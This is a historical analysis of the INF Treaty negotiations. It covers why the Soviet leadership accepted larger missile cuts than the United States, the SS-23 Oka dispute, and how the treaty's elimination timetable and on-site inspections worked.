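When the talks resumed in 1985, Moscow still wanted compensation for the British and French forces, which it now put at 178 missiles with 530 warheads. It offered to cut its 243 SS-20s in Europe to about that number of missiles. Washington replied on 1 November by proposing a limit of 140 launchers each in Europe, the number it expected to have there at the end of the year. The Soviet Union would have removed 103 of its 243 European launchers, about 42 per cent, and the same share of those in Asia. The United States would have removed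 none, and could even have added warheads by replacing Pershing II launchers, which held one missile each, with cruise missile launchers, which held more.

The Soviet Union dropped its demands about Britain and France in stages. In October 1985 Gorbachev suggested in Paris that their weapons could be discussed in separate talks. In January 1986 he offered to remove all American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles from Europe without keeping any SS-20s as compensation, provided that Britain and France did not expand their forces. By September his negotiators had dropped that condition too. They proposed 100 warheads each in Europe and accepted, for the first time, that the two superpowers should have equal numbers both there and worldwide.

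At Reykjavik the next month, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to move the 100 warheads out of Europe. The Soviet Union could keep 33 SS-20s in Asia, and the United States could keep 100 missiles on its own territory. Moscow then tried to bar the American missiles from Alaska, where they could reach the Soviet Union. Washington refused to give up the right to put them there, although Glitman saw little support for doing so.

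The table shows what each American proposal or joint formula would have required. The 1983 row uses the American count of SS-20s from January 1985, and the last two rows use Kemp's figures from the spring of 1987.

| Proposal | Soviet cut | American cut | Planned American missiles given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero option, 1981 | All, about 1,100 warheads | None | 572 |
| 420 warheads each worldwide, 1983 | 768 of 1,188 SS-20 warheads | None | 152 |
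| 140 launchers each in Europe, 1985 | 103 of 243 launchers in Europe, and the same share in Asia | None | 122 to 152 |
| 100 warheads each, none in Europe, 1986 | 1,300 of 1,400 warheads | 216 of 316 warheads | 256 |
| Global double zero, 1987 | All 1,400 warheads and all shorter-range missiles | All 316 warheads and the stored Pershing IAs | 256 |

The Soviet Union would have made the larger cut under all of these formulas. The formulas differed in how many American missiles Moscow would have had to accept in return for keeping some of its own.

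### A right to match missiles the United States did not have

By early 1987 the main unsettled question about numbers was what to do with shorter-range missiles. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency put the Soviet force at about 135 missiles, apparently counting only those on launchers, and the American force at zero. After Reykjavik, Moscow offered to freeze both sides at those levels. Washington wanted a common ceiling at the Soviet level, which would have allowed the United States to build up from zero. Soviet negotiators complained, accurately, that the Americans were asking for a build-up in a treaty about reductions.

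The secretary of state, George Shultz, took up the question with Gorbachev in Moscow on 14 April 1987. According to Glitman's ADST interview, Gorbachev made a series of offers. He first proposed to withdraw the missiles in East Germany and Czechoslovakia and freeze the rest. Shultz replied that a freeze would leave the two sides unequal. Gorbachev then suggested the Reykjavik formula of none in Europe and 100 each in Soviet Asia and the United States. Shultz rejected this too, because the missiles were easy to move. Finally Gorbachev proposed to eliminate them everywhere, and Shultz said the allies would have to be consulted.

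Shultz met the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, at 9:35 that evening and summarised what he thought they had agreed. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, the ceiling on shorter-range missiles would be the current Soviet total minus those that Moscow withdrew from East Germany and Czechoslovakia and destroyed. The United States would have a right "as a matter of principle" to match what remained. Further talks would decide the final level, which Gorbachev had said should be zero. A Soviet deputy foreign minister, Alexander Bessmertnykh, interrupted to say that not all of Shultz's points were agreed, but the memorandum does not specify which ones.

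The number of missiles the United States would have had the right to deploy depended on what Moscow counted. In November 1987 Moscow declared 387 shorter-range missiles at bases, 146 of them in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. If the numbers were similar in April, Shultz's formula would have set the ceiling at 241. The Soviet Union would have destroyed 146 missiles, and the United States could have deployed 241, up from none.

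The United States also had a quick way to acquire shorter-range missiles. It could remove one of the Pershing II's two rocket stages to make a shorter-range missile, which the Americans called the Pershing IB. Washington had said since 1985 that it wanted to be free to convert Pershing IIs withdrawn from Europe in this way. Moscow could therefore have signed a treaty removing the Pershing II and then seen a version of the same missile return to West Germany.

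The right to match made a positive ceiling less attractive to the Soviet Union. Under the freeze that Moscow wanted, it would have kept about 135 missiles and faced no American ones, which was clearly better for it than zero. Under a common ceiling of 135, it would have kept those missiles but might have faced 135 American ones. These could have threatened Soviet forces in Eastern Europe and, from far enough east, Soviet territory, while the Soviet missiles could not reach the United States. At zero, Moscow would have given up its own missiles but faced no American ones, so zero was better for it than the common ceiling if it feared the new American missiles more than it valued keeping its own.

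The same reasoning applied to intermediate-range missiles. Bohlen and colleagues conclude that the Soviet leaders preferred giving up all of theirs to facing Pershing IIs and cruise missiles in Europe and having to approve them in a treaty. Any common ceiling above zero in Europe would have meant approving those missiles.

An exchange in Geneva two months later suggests that conversion did worry Moscow. Over lunch on 17 June, General Nikolai Chervov of the Soviet defence ministry told Glitman that he would take home a proposal for zero in both classes of missile if the United States agreed to destroy its missiles rather than convert them. Washington replied informally that it would consider this. When Gorbachev accepted global double zero on 22 July, he made a ban on conversion one of his conditions, and the United States agreed to it within a week. Glitman later said that the deal spared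 Moscow the risk of a modern missile force in West Germany.

It is less certain that NATO would have used the right. After Moscow, Glitman argued in a briefing paper for Shultz that the allies had to either accept zero or deploy missiles to match the Soviet ones. West European governments had just been through years of protest over the first deployments and did not want a second round. Time's *Now Super Zero*, a news report from that spring, called Gorbachev "the man who keeps saying yes", and his offers made new missiles even harder to defend to voters. The West Germans agonised over the decision, but NATO's foreign ministers endorsed zero on 12 June. Soviet leaders may have suspected that NATO would not use the right, but before 1983 they had also hoped that protests would stop the first American missiles, and NATO had deployed them anyway.

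The last dispute over equality concerned West Germany's 72 Pershing IAs. A Soviet draft treaty of 27 April would have required the destruction of their American-owned warheads, and Gorbachev repeated the demand in July. Washington again refused to negotiate about an ally's weapons. On 26 August Schmidt's successor, Helmut Kohl, announced that West Germany would dismantle the missiles if the two superpowers scrapped all of theirs. The State Department's *INF Treaty* (1987) describes this as a unilateral declaration that was not part of the treaty. Kohl's announcement gave Moscow the removal of the missiles while keeping the treaty limited to the two superpowers, as Washington had insisted.

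Moscow received no such concession on the British and French forces. The treaty left both superpowers with zero, which satisfied the American idea of equality but left the West ahead by 178 missiles if counted the way the Soviets had two years earlier.

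## Why the Soviet leadership accepted the larger cut

The Soviet leaders who approved the INF Treaty knew they were giving up more missiles than the United States was. They accepted this mainly because the treaty would remove the Pershing II, and because they hoped it would lead quickly to a much larger agreement on long-range weapons. The treaty did remove the Pershing IIs, but the larger agreement came three years later than Gorbachev had planned.

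The political side of these decisions is better documented than the military side. Historians have notes from meetings of the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, along with memoranda to Gorbachev and transcripts of his talks with American officials. The archives of the Soviet General Staff remain closed, so historians know the military's reasoning mostly from memoirs and interviews.

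### Untying the package

At Reykjavik in October 1986, Moscow offered its cuts in intermediate-range missiles only as part of a package. The package also included deep cuts in long-range weapons and limits on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's programme to develop missile defences, some of them in space. Reagan refused the limits on SDI, and the package failed. Savranskaya and Blanton write in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* that the Soviet defence ministry had agreed to the missile cuts only because they were tied to the rest of the package.

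In early February 1987 a group of prominent Americans, including the former secretary of state Henry Kissinger, visited Moscow. They told Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, that the package made progress impossible. Akhromeyev defended the package, but Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest advisers, thought the visitors were right. On 25 February he sent Gorbachev a long memorandum about their visit.

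Yakovlev's case rested mostly on American politics. Reagan had less than two years left in office, and the Iran–Contra scandal, over secret arms sales to Iran, had weakened him. The Republican right was strong and hostile to arms control. Yakovlev argued that if Gorbachev wanted a treaty on long-range weapons with this president, he had to sign a separate agreement on intermediate-range missiles first, and soon. More immediately, the Soviet Union was about to resume nuclear testing, on 26 February, and a new peace initiative would limit the damage to its reputation in Europe. The National Security Archive finds it surprising that his only point about Soviet security was that the necessary concessions would not harm it.

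The Politburo met the next day. Gorbachev said the Geneva talks were heading for deadlock. Andrei Gromyko, who had been foreign minister for 28 years, asked whether they should take the SS-20s out of the package, since agreeing to everything at once would require too much wisdom of America. Yegor Ligachev, the party's second-ranking official, said this would not weaken the country's defences and would win over public opinion. Shevardnadze wanted something to offset the nuclear test. The defence minister, Marshal Sergei Sokolov, also spoke in favour. Gorbachev closed the discussion by telling them to untie the package, and announced the decision on 28 February.

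The Politburo's unanimity is weak evidence of what each man believed. The National Security Archive thinks the leaders had probably settled the matter beforehand in the Walnut Room, next to the meeting hall. In the surviving notes, nobody mentions how many missiles each side would have to destroy.

The decision was easier because Gorbachev had become less afraid of SDI. Soviet physicists such as Evgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev had advised him that the system would not work. He had told the Politburo to stop fearing it as early as March 1986, but took almost a year to act on that view. If SDI was not much of a threat, Moscow had little reason to hold up a missile agreement in order to stop it.

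### What the leaders expected to gain

At a meeting to prepare for a summit, Gorbachev called the Pershing IIs "a gun pressed to our temple". Soviet leaders feared that these missiles could destroy their command centres within minutes, before anyone had ordered retaliation. American specialists doubted that the missiles could do this, because they rated their range and accuracy lower than Soviet officials did. Moscow was about 2,000 kilometres from the West German bases, slightly beyond the missile's official range. But the Americans never convinced Gorbachev, and he decided based on what he believed the missile could do. His supporters in the military argued that the United States was scrapping the weapons most likely to turn a local war into a general one.

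Soviet planners also had doubts about the kind of war the SS-20 was suited for. Warsaw Pact plans assumed that the Pact's armies would advance 150 kilometres a day across Europe. General Staff studies in 1968 and 1972 found that on a nuclear battlefield the armies would advance less than 50 kilometres a day, and that most of the soldiers would die of radiation poisoning. By the mid-1970s the planners had concluded that a nuclear war in Europe would cancel the Pact's advantage in conventional forces.

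Moscow deployed the SS-20 anyway. Vitaly Kataev, a Communist Party official who oversaw the defence industry, told American interviewers after the Cold War that a few party secretaries and the defence minister had made the decision without expert advice, under pressure from missile designers and factories. His account comes from one interview, but it would explain why the General Staff was willing to trade the missile away.

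In 1985 Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, and a small group of officers secretly drafted a plan to abolish all nuclear weapons in stages, which Gorbachev made public in January 1986. In the first stage, both superpowers would remove their intermediate-range missiles from Europe. General Viktor Starodubov, an arms control expert, recalled Akhromeyev reasoning that if the Americans happened to agree, the Soviet Union could make full use of its advantage in conventional weapons. The drafters thought American agreement very unlikely, so the plan does not prove that they were ready to carry it out. But Akhromeyev had endorsed removing the SS-20s from Europe a year before the package was split up, which made it harder for the military to object later.

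The economic motive was real but is easy to overstate. The CIA's Directorate of Intelligence, in *Gorbachev and the Military* (1987), estimated that Soviet economic growth had fallen from 4.0 per cent a year in 1966–75 to 2.2 per cent in 1981–84. The directorate thought Gorbachev wanted "breathing room" from military competition so that he could invest in civilian industry. Better relations with Washington would help with that, but scrapping these missiles would save very little. The Soviet military put the saving at $80 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pact to Free Troops, Save $80 Million, Soviet Military Says*. In October 1987 the prime minister, Nikolai Ryzhkov, told the Politburo that the budget deficit was 84 billion roubles, more than a thousand times as much at the official exchange rate. It was also uncertain that any savings would go to civilian industry. When the Politburo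 discussed the question that April, Gorbachev joked that Lev Zaikov, the party secretary for the defence industry, wanted to spend the money on other missiles.

Gorbachev also wanted to change how Europeans saw the Soviet Union. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, told him in Moscow at the end of March 1987 that Soviet forces in Europe frightened people who remembered the invasions of Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. He repeated her point several times in the Politburo. At a Politburo session on 8 May, he called for "trust, trust, and trust once again" in dealing with the West, but warned that any troop withdrawal must not look like a retreat (*Gorbachev discusses De-Militarization*, notes of the session).

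NZPA-Reuter's *Gorbachev moves to revitalise stalling talks* reported that Moscow's offer in July to give up its last missiles in Asia came as a surprise. Edward Rowny, an American arms negotiator, recalled in an oral history from the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers that Japan and China had both pressed Moscow to accept zero worldwide. Their diplomats argued that zero was easier to verify, which would help the treaty through the US Senate, and did not mention that their countries wanted to stop being targets. Rowny was describing other countries' diplomacy, so it is hard to tell how much difference their pressure made.

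The largest gain Gorbachev hoped for was START, a treaty to halve both sides' long-range nuclear forces. He wanted to sign it in 1988, before Reagan left office. In a letter to Reagan on 28 October 1987, he proposed to "crown" the president's coming visit to Moscow with that agreement.

Gorbachev told the Politburo on 9 July 1987 that the Soviet Union would accept zero in both classes of missile. He raised the unequal numbers himself because some of his own officers had criticised them. According to the National Security Archive, he said that even disproportionate cuts were justified because the aim was to "clear Europe from nuclear weapons". He called for a "third zero", the removal of tactical nuclear weapons, which have still shorter ranges. He also said that including the shorter-range missiles would "deliver a blow" to the Pershing IBs in West Germany, although Washington had not yet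 converted any Pershing IIs into IBs.

Gorbachev defended the exchange to his colleagues by arguing that it would achieve something well beyond the treaty itself. He did not tell them that it was numerically fair.

### The Oka

The Soviet military found it hardest to give up the SS-23, which it called the Oka. This was a modern, highly mobile missile that the army had only recently begun to deploy. The military believed that the missile's declared range of 400 kilometres put it outside the treaty, and that Gorbachev was needlessly giving up 239 of them, about one in eight of the missiles in the Soviet cut.

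George Shultz raised the SS-23 with Gorbachev in Moscow on 14 April 1987. He claimed a right to match Soviet shorter-range missiles and said that if Moscow left the SS-23 out of the agreement, the United States would have to deploy similar missiles in Europe. Shevardnadze had agreed in principle the day before to include shorter-range missiles, and Gorbachev confirmed it. Gorbachev complained repeatedly that the Americans kept demanding concessions, and Shultz replied, "I'm weeping for you."

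Akhromeyev normally attended such meetings, but Gorbachev and Shevardnadze did not invite him to this part of the talks. He joined them later, when they had moved on to long-range weapons, and nobody told him what they had conceded. The next day's newspapers implied that he had been present throughout, and Shevardnadze wrote in his memoirs that the marshal had sat beside Gorbachev during the negotiations on shorter-range missiles. The transcripts support Akhromeyev's account. Savranskaya and Blanton found that the only Soviet officials present for that discussion were Gorbachev, Shevardnadze and Anatoly Dobrynin, a former ambassador to Washington.

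The Politburo did not hear much about it either. On 16 April Gorbachev reported that the conversation with Shultz had been good but empty. In the surviving notes he says in passing that the Soviet Union will eliminate its "operational-tactical" missiles, a category that included the Oka, but does not name the missile or mention the dispute over its range.

Sokolov, who had supported untying the package in February, called the Oka decision a "state crime". At the end of May a West German amateur pilot, Mathias Rust, flew a Cessna through Soviet air defences and landed in central Moscow. Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace Sokolov with General Dmitry Yazov, who owed him his position. Akhromeyev wrote that officers who reopened the question at party meetings were threatened with disciplinary action, and that the military gave in only about a week before the Washington summit.

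In his memoirs, Akhromeyev treated the concession as simply a mistake, but papers that Kataev kept complicate his account. On 16 October 1987 Akhromeyev presented two items on the missiles to the Five, the senior Soviet committee on arms control, including whether to tell the Americans the Oka's actual range. The papers for the meeting put it at up to 600 kilometres with a modification called the Oka-U. Their drafters advised Moscow not to disclose this, but to keep to the tested figure of 400 and propose lowering the treaty's minimum range to match. The ban would then have covered the Lance-2, an American missile planned for Europe, but the minimum stayed at 500 kilometres.

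The 600-kilometre figure may apply only to the modified version, in which case the missiles at Soviet bases could have had the range Moscow declared. Even so, the Americans had good reason to distrust a missile that Moscow could modify to exceed the limit. The Soviet military also had a legal point, since the Oka had never flown farther than 400 kilometres in tests and the ban covered it only because the two governments agreed to list it by name.

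Soviet officers generally supported eliminating both sides' intermediate-range missiles. They objected mainly to giving up the shorter-range ones, a category in which the United States had nothing deployed to give up in return.

### Defending the numbers at home

In early 1988 the Supreme Soviet, the country's parliament, held hearings on the treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Critics Scarce as Soviets Open INF 'Hearings'* reports that Ligachev, Shevardnadze and Yazov defended it on television against critics they did not name. The parliament had never publicly rejected a proposal from the party leadership, so approval was not in doubt.

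Akhromeyev told one session that the Soviet Union would lose fewer modern medium-range missiles than the United States, 650 against 689. His figure counted only the SS-20s. Leaving out the old SS-4s and SS-5s was reasonable, since the Soviet Union had been replacing them. But he also left out the 84 SSC-X-4 cruise missiles, which were newer than the SS-20 and would have raised the Soviet figure to 734. Speaking only of medium-range missiles also let him avoid mentioning the shorter-range Oka.

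The chairman of that session, Georgy Kornienko, said that the treaty's few opponents did not trust "the imperialists". He and Akhromeyev later attacked the way Gorbachev and Shevardnadze had given up the Oka in a joint memoir. Their public support in 1988 is therefore weak evidence of what they thought, but it shows that officials who disliked part of the cut could still find a respectable way to present it.

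### Which gains arrived

| What Moscow hoped for | What happened |
|---|---|
| Removal of the Pershing IIs and American cruise missiles | The United States destroyed them all by May 1991 and did not convert any to shorter range |
| A treaty in 1988 to halve long-range nuclear forces | Gorbachev signed START with Reagan's successor, George H. W. Bush, in July 1991 |
| New limits on SDI | Reagan accepted none |
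| A "third zero" for tactical nuclear weapons in Europe | The treaty left them out, and NATO's plans to modernise them became a problem for Moscow in 1989 |
| A better reputation in the West | By late 1987, American government polls found Gorbachev more popular than Reagan in Britain, West Germany, Italy and France |
| Relief for the economy | The direct saving was small, and the Oka was expensive to destroy |

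The removal of the Pershing II was the only major military gain Moscow could be sure of when it signed, because the treaty required it. The other gains depended on later American decisions, and Washington had given Gorbachev little reason to expect them. In the October 1987 talks, he pressed Shultz to draft the main provisions of START and got no clear answer. On 10 November, Reagan signed a directive that the summit "must in no way complicate" support for SDI.

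Gorbachev did not consider the summit a disappointment. His adviser Anatoly Chernyaev listed progress on several START questions, including warhead limits, and noted that the meeting could easily have produced only the missile treaty. On 17 December Gorbachev told the Politburo that the whole development of relations with the United States had depended on resolving the issue of these missiles.

### Western critics who thought Moscow had won

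Some prominent Americans believed that the Soviet Union had gained more from the treaty than the United States had. They included former president Richard Nixon, Kissinger, and Brent Scowcroft, President Ford's former national security adviser. They argued that NATO relied on nuclear weapons to offset the larger Soviet army, and that the treaty removed some of those weapons while leaving the army in place. If they were right, Moscow's acceptance is easy to explain, because the treaty improved its military position even though it gave up more missiles.

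Starodubov's account of Akhromeyev's reasoning suggests that the critics understood the Soviet General Staff rather well. But NATO still had nuclear weapons on aircraft and submarines, and the Soviet Union gave up missiles that threatened NATO's ports and airfields, which would also have mattered in a conventional war.

The critics had a sound argument about the balance of forces in 1987, but they also assumed that the Soviet advantage in conventional forces would last, and they misjudged what Gorbachev would do about it. Moscow had proposed in June 1986 that both sides cut their conventional forces in Europe by 25 per cent. During the Washington summit, Akhromeyev admitted to the American military chiefs for the first time that there were imbalances, including a Soviet advantage in tanks. Gorbachev then announced large unilateral cuts at the United Nations in December 1988. Few people in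 Washington had expected this. Two weeks before the summit, Robert Gates, the deputy director of the CIA, had predicted that Gorbachev would agree only to reductions that protected existing Soviet advantages.

### Pressure, new thinking and public opinion

One common explanation is that Western strength forced Moscow to give way. The best evidence for this is the Soviet response to the Pershing II. Moscow rejected the zero option in 1981, when the American missiles were only planned, and accepted it after NATO had deployed them. Gorbachev's private remarks show that the threat troubled him and was not simply a bargaining point.

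The timing fits the pressure explanation less well. When the missiles arrived in 1983, Moscow left the talks and prepared for a long confrontation. Dobrynin, then the Soviet ambassador in Washington, wrote that Reagan's belligerence had the opposite of its intended effect. The important concessions came only after Gorbachev took power in 1985. The evidence that SDI was the source of pressure is weaker still, because Gorbachev stopped making limits on SDI a condition for the missile treaty when he had become less afraid of the program.

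Soviet leaders rejected the idea that American power had changed their policy. Notes of a Politburo session in December 1988, published by the National Security Archive, record a warning that this view was harmful because it would encourage a new American administration to continue the arms race. The warning concerns the effects of the idea and does not settle whether the idea was true.

The second common explanation is Gorbachev's "new thinking", the belief that a country could not make itself secure by military means alone. It included the principle of "reasonable sufficiency", under which the Soviet Union needed enough weapons to deter an attack but did not have to match its opponents in every category. A leader who believed this could accept a larger cut without feeling that he had lost. In January 1986 Chernyaev wrote in his diary that Gorbachev seemed determined to end the arms race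 no matter what, because he had recognised that nobody would attack the Soviet Union even if it disarmed completely.

However, Gorbachev bargained hard in 1987 over converted Pershing IIs and West Germany's old Pershing IAs, so he evidently still worried about American missiles. And the General Staff, not the reformers, had drafted the disarmament plan he adopted in 1986.

Public opinion affected when Gorbachev acted. Yakovlev and Shevardnadze wanted a new initiative in February 1987 to offset the nuclear test. But Western sympathy could also make Moscow less willing to compromise, as it probably had before 1983, when Soviet leaders were counting on the protests.

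Pressure and new thinking probably both mattered. Without the deployments, the United States would have had no Pershing IIs to give up in exchange for Soviet missiles. If Gorbachev's predecessor, Konstantin Chernenko, had lived and kept to his policies, the Pershing IIs would probably have stayed in West Germany. The relative weight of pressure and new thinking remains a matter of judgement.

### Conditions for accepting a larger cut

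The Soviet case points to six conditions under which a government might accept a larger cut than its rival. One case cannot show that all six are necessary, but each suggests a question to ask about another government.

1. The agreement removes a particular threat that the government's leaders already fear. Did they complain about it in private, before anyone offered to remove it?
2. The government can manage without what it gives up. What else could it use for the same purposes, and do its own experts think that would be enough?
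3. The leaders expect the rival to build up if they refuse. Does the rival have the means to do so, and has it carried out such a threat before?
4. The leaders believe that the agreement will lead to something they want more. What is it, and would they still sign if they thought it would arrive years late or not at all?
5. The leader can overrule the institutions that lose the most. Has he or she recently bypassed them, or dismissed their chiefs, and survived?
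6. Officials can defend the larger cut at home. Is there an accurate figure by which the exchange looks fair, or a popular goal that would justify an unequal one?

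## How the cuts were scheduled and inspected

The INF Treaty gave the United States and the Soviet Union the same three-year timetable and the same inspection rights. Like the ban itself, these rules required more of the Soviet Union, which had to cut much faster at first and open about four times as many sites to foreign inspectors.

### The timetable

In negotiating the schedule, Washington wanted the Soviet Union to come down early to the American level, while Moscow wanted both countries to cut by equal percentages from the first day, over five years. According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, they compromised in late 1987. Both countries would start at once and finish in three years, but they had to be at the same level before the final phase began.

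The deadlines below come from the treaty text published by the American Presidency Project, counted from 1 June 1988.

| Deadline | What each country had to have done |
|---|---|
| 90 days (30 August 1988) | Moved its deployed shorter-range missiles, and all launchers for such missiles, to destruction sites |
| 6 months (1 December 1988) | Destroyed missiles it had tested but never deployed |
| 12 months (1 June 1989) | Moved its stored shorter-range missiles to destruction sites |
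| 18 months (1 December 1989) | Destroyed all its shorter-range missiles |
| 29 months (1 November 1990) | Cut its intermediate-range missiles to the interim ceilings |
| 3 years (1 June 1991) | Destroyed everything else |

Article IV set four interim ceilings, all measured in warheads. Each country's deployed launchers could carry no more than 171 warheads, and its deployed missiles no more than 180. Including stored equipment, the limits were 200 each for launchers and missiles. A Soviet force made up entirely of SS-20s could therefore have had 66 missiles, 60 of them deployed.

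The next table applies the ceiling on all missiles to the stocks declared for November 1987, counting each missile at its maximum number of warheads. It uses the original American list, without the six missiles added in May 1988.

| Intermediate-range warheads | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Declared stock | 2,126 | 689 |
| Cut needed in the first 29 months | 1,926 (91%) | 489 (71%) |
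| Average cut per month | 66 | 17 |
| Cut left for the last seven months | 200 | 200 |
| Average cut per month | 29 | 29 |

In the first phase, the Soviet Union had to cut nearly four times as many warheads a month as the United States, and a larger share of its stock. It had to eliminate its entire surplus of 1,437 warheads over the United States in that phase. Equal percentage cuts would have preserved the surplus for longer. With both forces halved, the Soviet Union would still have had 1,063 warheads and the United States about 345.

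During the first phase, Article IV barred each country from letting ballistic missiles become a larger share of its intermediate-range force than they had been in November 1987. This restricted only the United States, because all the Soviet missiles in this count were ballistic. The American share was 36 per cent, so a remaining force of 200 missiles could include about 72 Pershing IIs. Moscow had wanted the Pershings eliminated early, while Washington wanted to keep some until the end. The rule let Washington keep some, but prevented it from scrapping its cruise missiles first and keeping mainly Pershings.

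The early deadline for shorter-range missiles mainly affected the Soviet Union, because the United States had none at bases. The Soviet Union had to clear 387 from its bases within 90 days, a step American officials called the "corral", according to the White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message from the President of the United States* (1988), which explained the treaty to the Senate. Each country also had to keep the missiles at least 1,000 kilometres from their launchers until they were destroyed, so that nobody could quickly reunite the two. The Soviet Union sent its missiles to Saryozek in Kazakhstan and the launchers to Stankovo in Belorussia.

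### How a missile was destroyed

The treaty prescribed a method for each type of missile. For an SS-20, the steps were as follows:

1. The Soviet Union gave at least 30 days' notice of the date, the place and the number of missiles.
2. Soviet crews could take out the nuclear devices and guidance equipment before the missile reached the destruction site.
3. An American inspector confirmed the type and number of missiles, and could ask to see inside the launch canisters.
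4. The crews blew up the missile in its canister or burned its stages.
5. They burned, crushed or blew up any fuel, nozzles and casings that were left, and flattened the empty front section.
6. A Soviet representative and the leader of the American team both signed a statement of what the crews had destroyed. The Soviet Union then had 48 hours to send formal notice, and only after that did the missile count as eliminated.

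Moscow had pressed for the destruction of American warheads as well. Washington refused, partly because it thought this would be very hard to verify.

If the crews burned a stage, the inspector first checked that it carried no instruments for collecting data, then watched until the burn ended. Burning a stage also tests it, and the data could have helped a country that was secretly keeping missiles. For the same reason, the United States at first opposed letting either side destroy missiles by launching them. It agreed after the two sides barred the collection of flight data, except for unencrypted signals needed for range safety.

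Crews sawed cruise missiles in half lengthwise and cut off their wings and tails. They had to make these cuts away from the joints so that nobody could bolt the pieces back together. They also had to cut the American launchers in two. But for an SS-20 launcher, crews removed the launching equipment and cut at least 78 centimetres off the chassis behind the rear axle, which presumably left the Soviet Union with a heavy vehicle it could still use.

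The two governments could adjust these methods without another vote in the US Senate. In December 1989 they agreed to let crews blow up the front section of an SS-20 instead of flattening it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*. In May 1991, at the Kapustin Yar test range, an American navy captain and a Soviet colonel signed the report on the last of the 654 SS-20s. Their photograph is on the cover of Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the official history of the American inspection agency.

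### The types of inspection

| Inspection | Purpose | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Check the lists of missiles and equipment as of 1 June 1988 | July and August 1988, ten inspectors per team |
| Elimination | Watch the destruction | No annual quota, 20 inspectors per team |
| Close-out | Confirm that a site had stopped all banned activity | Within 60 days of its scheduled closure |
| Short-notice | Check current numbers at a listed site, or that a closed one was still empty | 20 a year for three years, then 15 for five years and 10 for five years |
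| Permanent post | Watch the gates of one missile factory in each country | Up to 30 inspectors, for up to 13 years |

The short-notice inspections were meant to catch a site unprepared. The visiting team announced its arrival in the country at least 16 hours ahead, but did not say where it wanted to go. It named the site between four and 24 hours after its expected arrival. The host then had one hour to stop missiles and related equipment from leaving the site, and nine hours to get the inspectors there.

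The inspectors normally had 24 hours at the site. They could patrol the perimeter, search vehicles as they left, and look inside any building or container large enough to hold a banned item. Soviet negotiators had at first wanted inspectors only to count the missiles that the host showed them, which would have checked the host's count but would not have revealed any missiles it had hidden.

The permanent posts were needed because the treaty banned the SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, an intercontinental missile with a similar-looking first stage. The Votkinsk factory in Russia had assembled the SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25. Soviet officials disclosed the resemblance in October 1987. An inspector could not easily tell the stages apart by eye, so the factory might have gone on making SS-20s while claiming to make SS-25s. American inspectors moved in on 2 July 1988. They had the right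 to image every missile canister that left the factory, and to open eight a year and measure the stages inside.

In return, Soviet inspectors watched the Hercules plant at Magna, Utah, which had made stages for the Pershing II. They checked every departing vehicle long enough to hold a banned missile, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*. The Magna post existed mainly for reciprocity, since the United States had no factory assembling a lookalike missile. Both countries would have lost the right to a post if, from the third year, the Soviet Union had also stopped such assembly for 12 months.

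Because of the SS-25, the treaty also let the United States check by satellite that no SS-20s were kept at SS-25 bases. Up to six times a year, it could ask the Soviet Union to open the garage roofs at one of these bases and bring out the missiles within six hours. Both countries had this right, but it applied only to mobile intercontinental missiles, so in practice only the Soviet Union had to comply.

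### Equal rights, unequal numbers of sites

Harahan counts 130 Soviet and 31 American sites open to inspection. International Information Programs, a State Department office, gives 133 for the Soviet Union. The Soviet sites included those in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, while the American sites were in the United States and five allied countries.

| | Inspections by Americans | Inspections by Soviets or Russians |
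|---|---|---|
| Sites open to inspection | 130 | 31 |
| Baseline inspections, July and August 1988 | 114 | 31 |
| All inspections in a later tally | 452 | 270 |

The baseline figures come from a history kept by the Federation of American Scientists. The 114 American inspections covered 129 sites. The one site left out was evidently Votkinsk, which had a permanent inspection post instead. Together, the two countries' inspectors counted 7,681 missiles, launchers and other listed items.

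The host country had to provide food, lodging and transport for visiting teams, except those at the permanent posts. This rule probably cost the Soviet Union more, because it received more visits, but the United States had to do more inspecting. In 60 days the US Air Force flew 54 missions from Frankfurt to Moscow and 31 from Japan to Ulan-Ude in eastern Siberia, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Americans initially estimated that inspecting and escorting would take up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year.

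The short-notice quota, by contrast, let Soviet teams cover a larger share of sites. With 20 inspections a year, they could visit nearly two-thirds of the 31 American sites, while American teams could visit only about 15 per cent of the 130 Soviet ones. If both countries spread their visits evenly, a given American site was about four times as likely to be inspected as a Soviet one. Equal quotas may also explain why the two sides' inspection totals were closer after the baseline period. In the first two months, the Americans made 3.7 times as many inspections as the other side. After that, the Federation of American Scientists counts 338 American inspections and 239 by the other side, a ratio of 1.4.

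The negotiators chose equal numbers for inspections, as they had for missiles. Quotas proportional to the number of sites would have given Washington about four inspections for each one by Moscow and made each site equally likely to be visited.

### Why zero is easier to check

Until July 1987, the negotiators were writing rules for a treaty that would have let each side keep 100 warheads. For the Soviet Union, that meant 33 SS-20s. If an American satellite had photographed ten SS-20s on a road in Siberia under that treaty, the photograph would not have proved a violation, because all ten might have been among the permitted 33. Washington would have had to find 24 more and be sure that it had not counted any missile twice. Under a complete ban, finding a single SS-20 would have been enough to prove a violation.

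A limit above zero also allows the activities needed to keep missiles usable. A country with 33 SS-20s has to train crews, make spare parts and occasionally fly a missile to check that the rest still work. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency notes that the two sides could not ban production and flight tests while they expected to keep some missiles. Once they had agreed to reach zero within a short period, they could ban both. The White House argued that the bans would also weaken any hidden force, because its owner would probably be caught if it tested the missiles realistically, and would lose confidence in them without such tests.

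For the 100-warhead treaty, Washington had wanted the right to inspect any place in either country where missiles might be hidden. After Moscow accepted a total ban, Washington settled for inspections at listed sites. This change is only partial evidence that a ban needs less inspection. Soviet inspectors would have had the same right, so American officials also had to consider what they might see in sensitive facilities or on private property.

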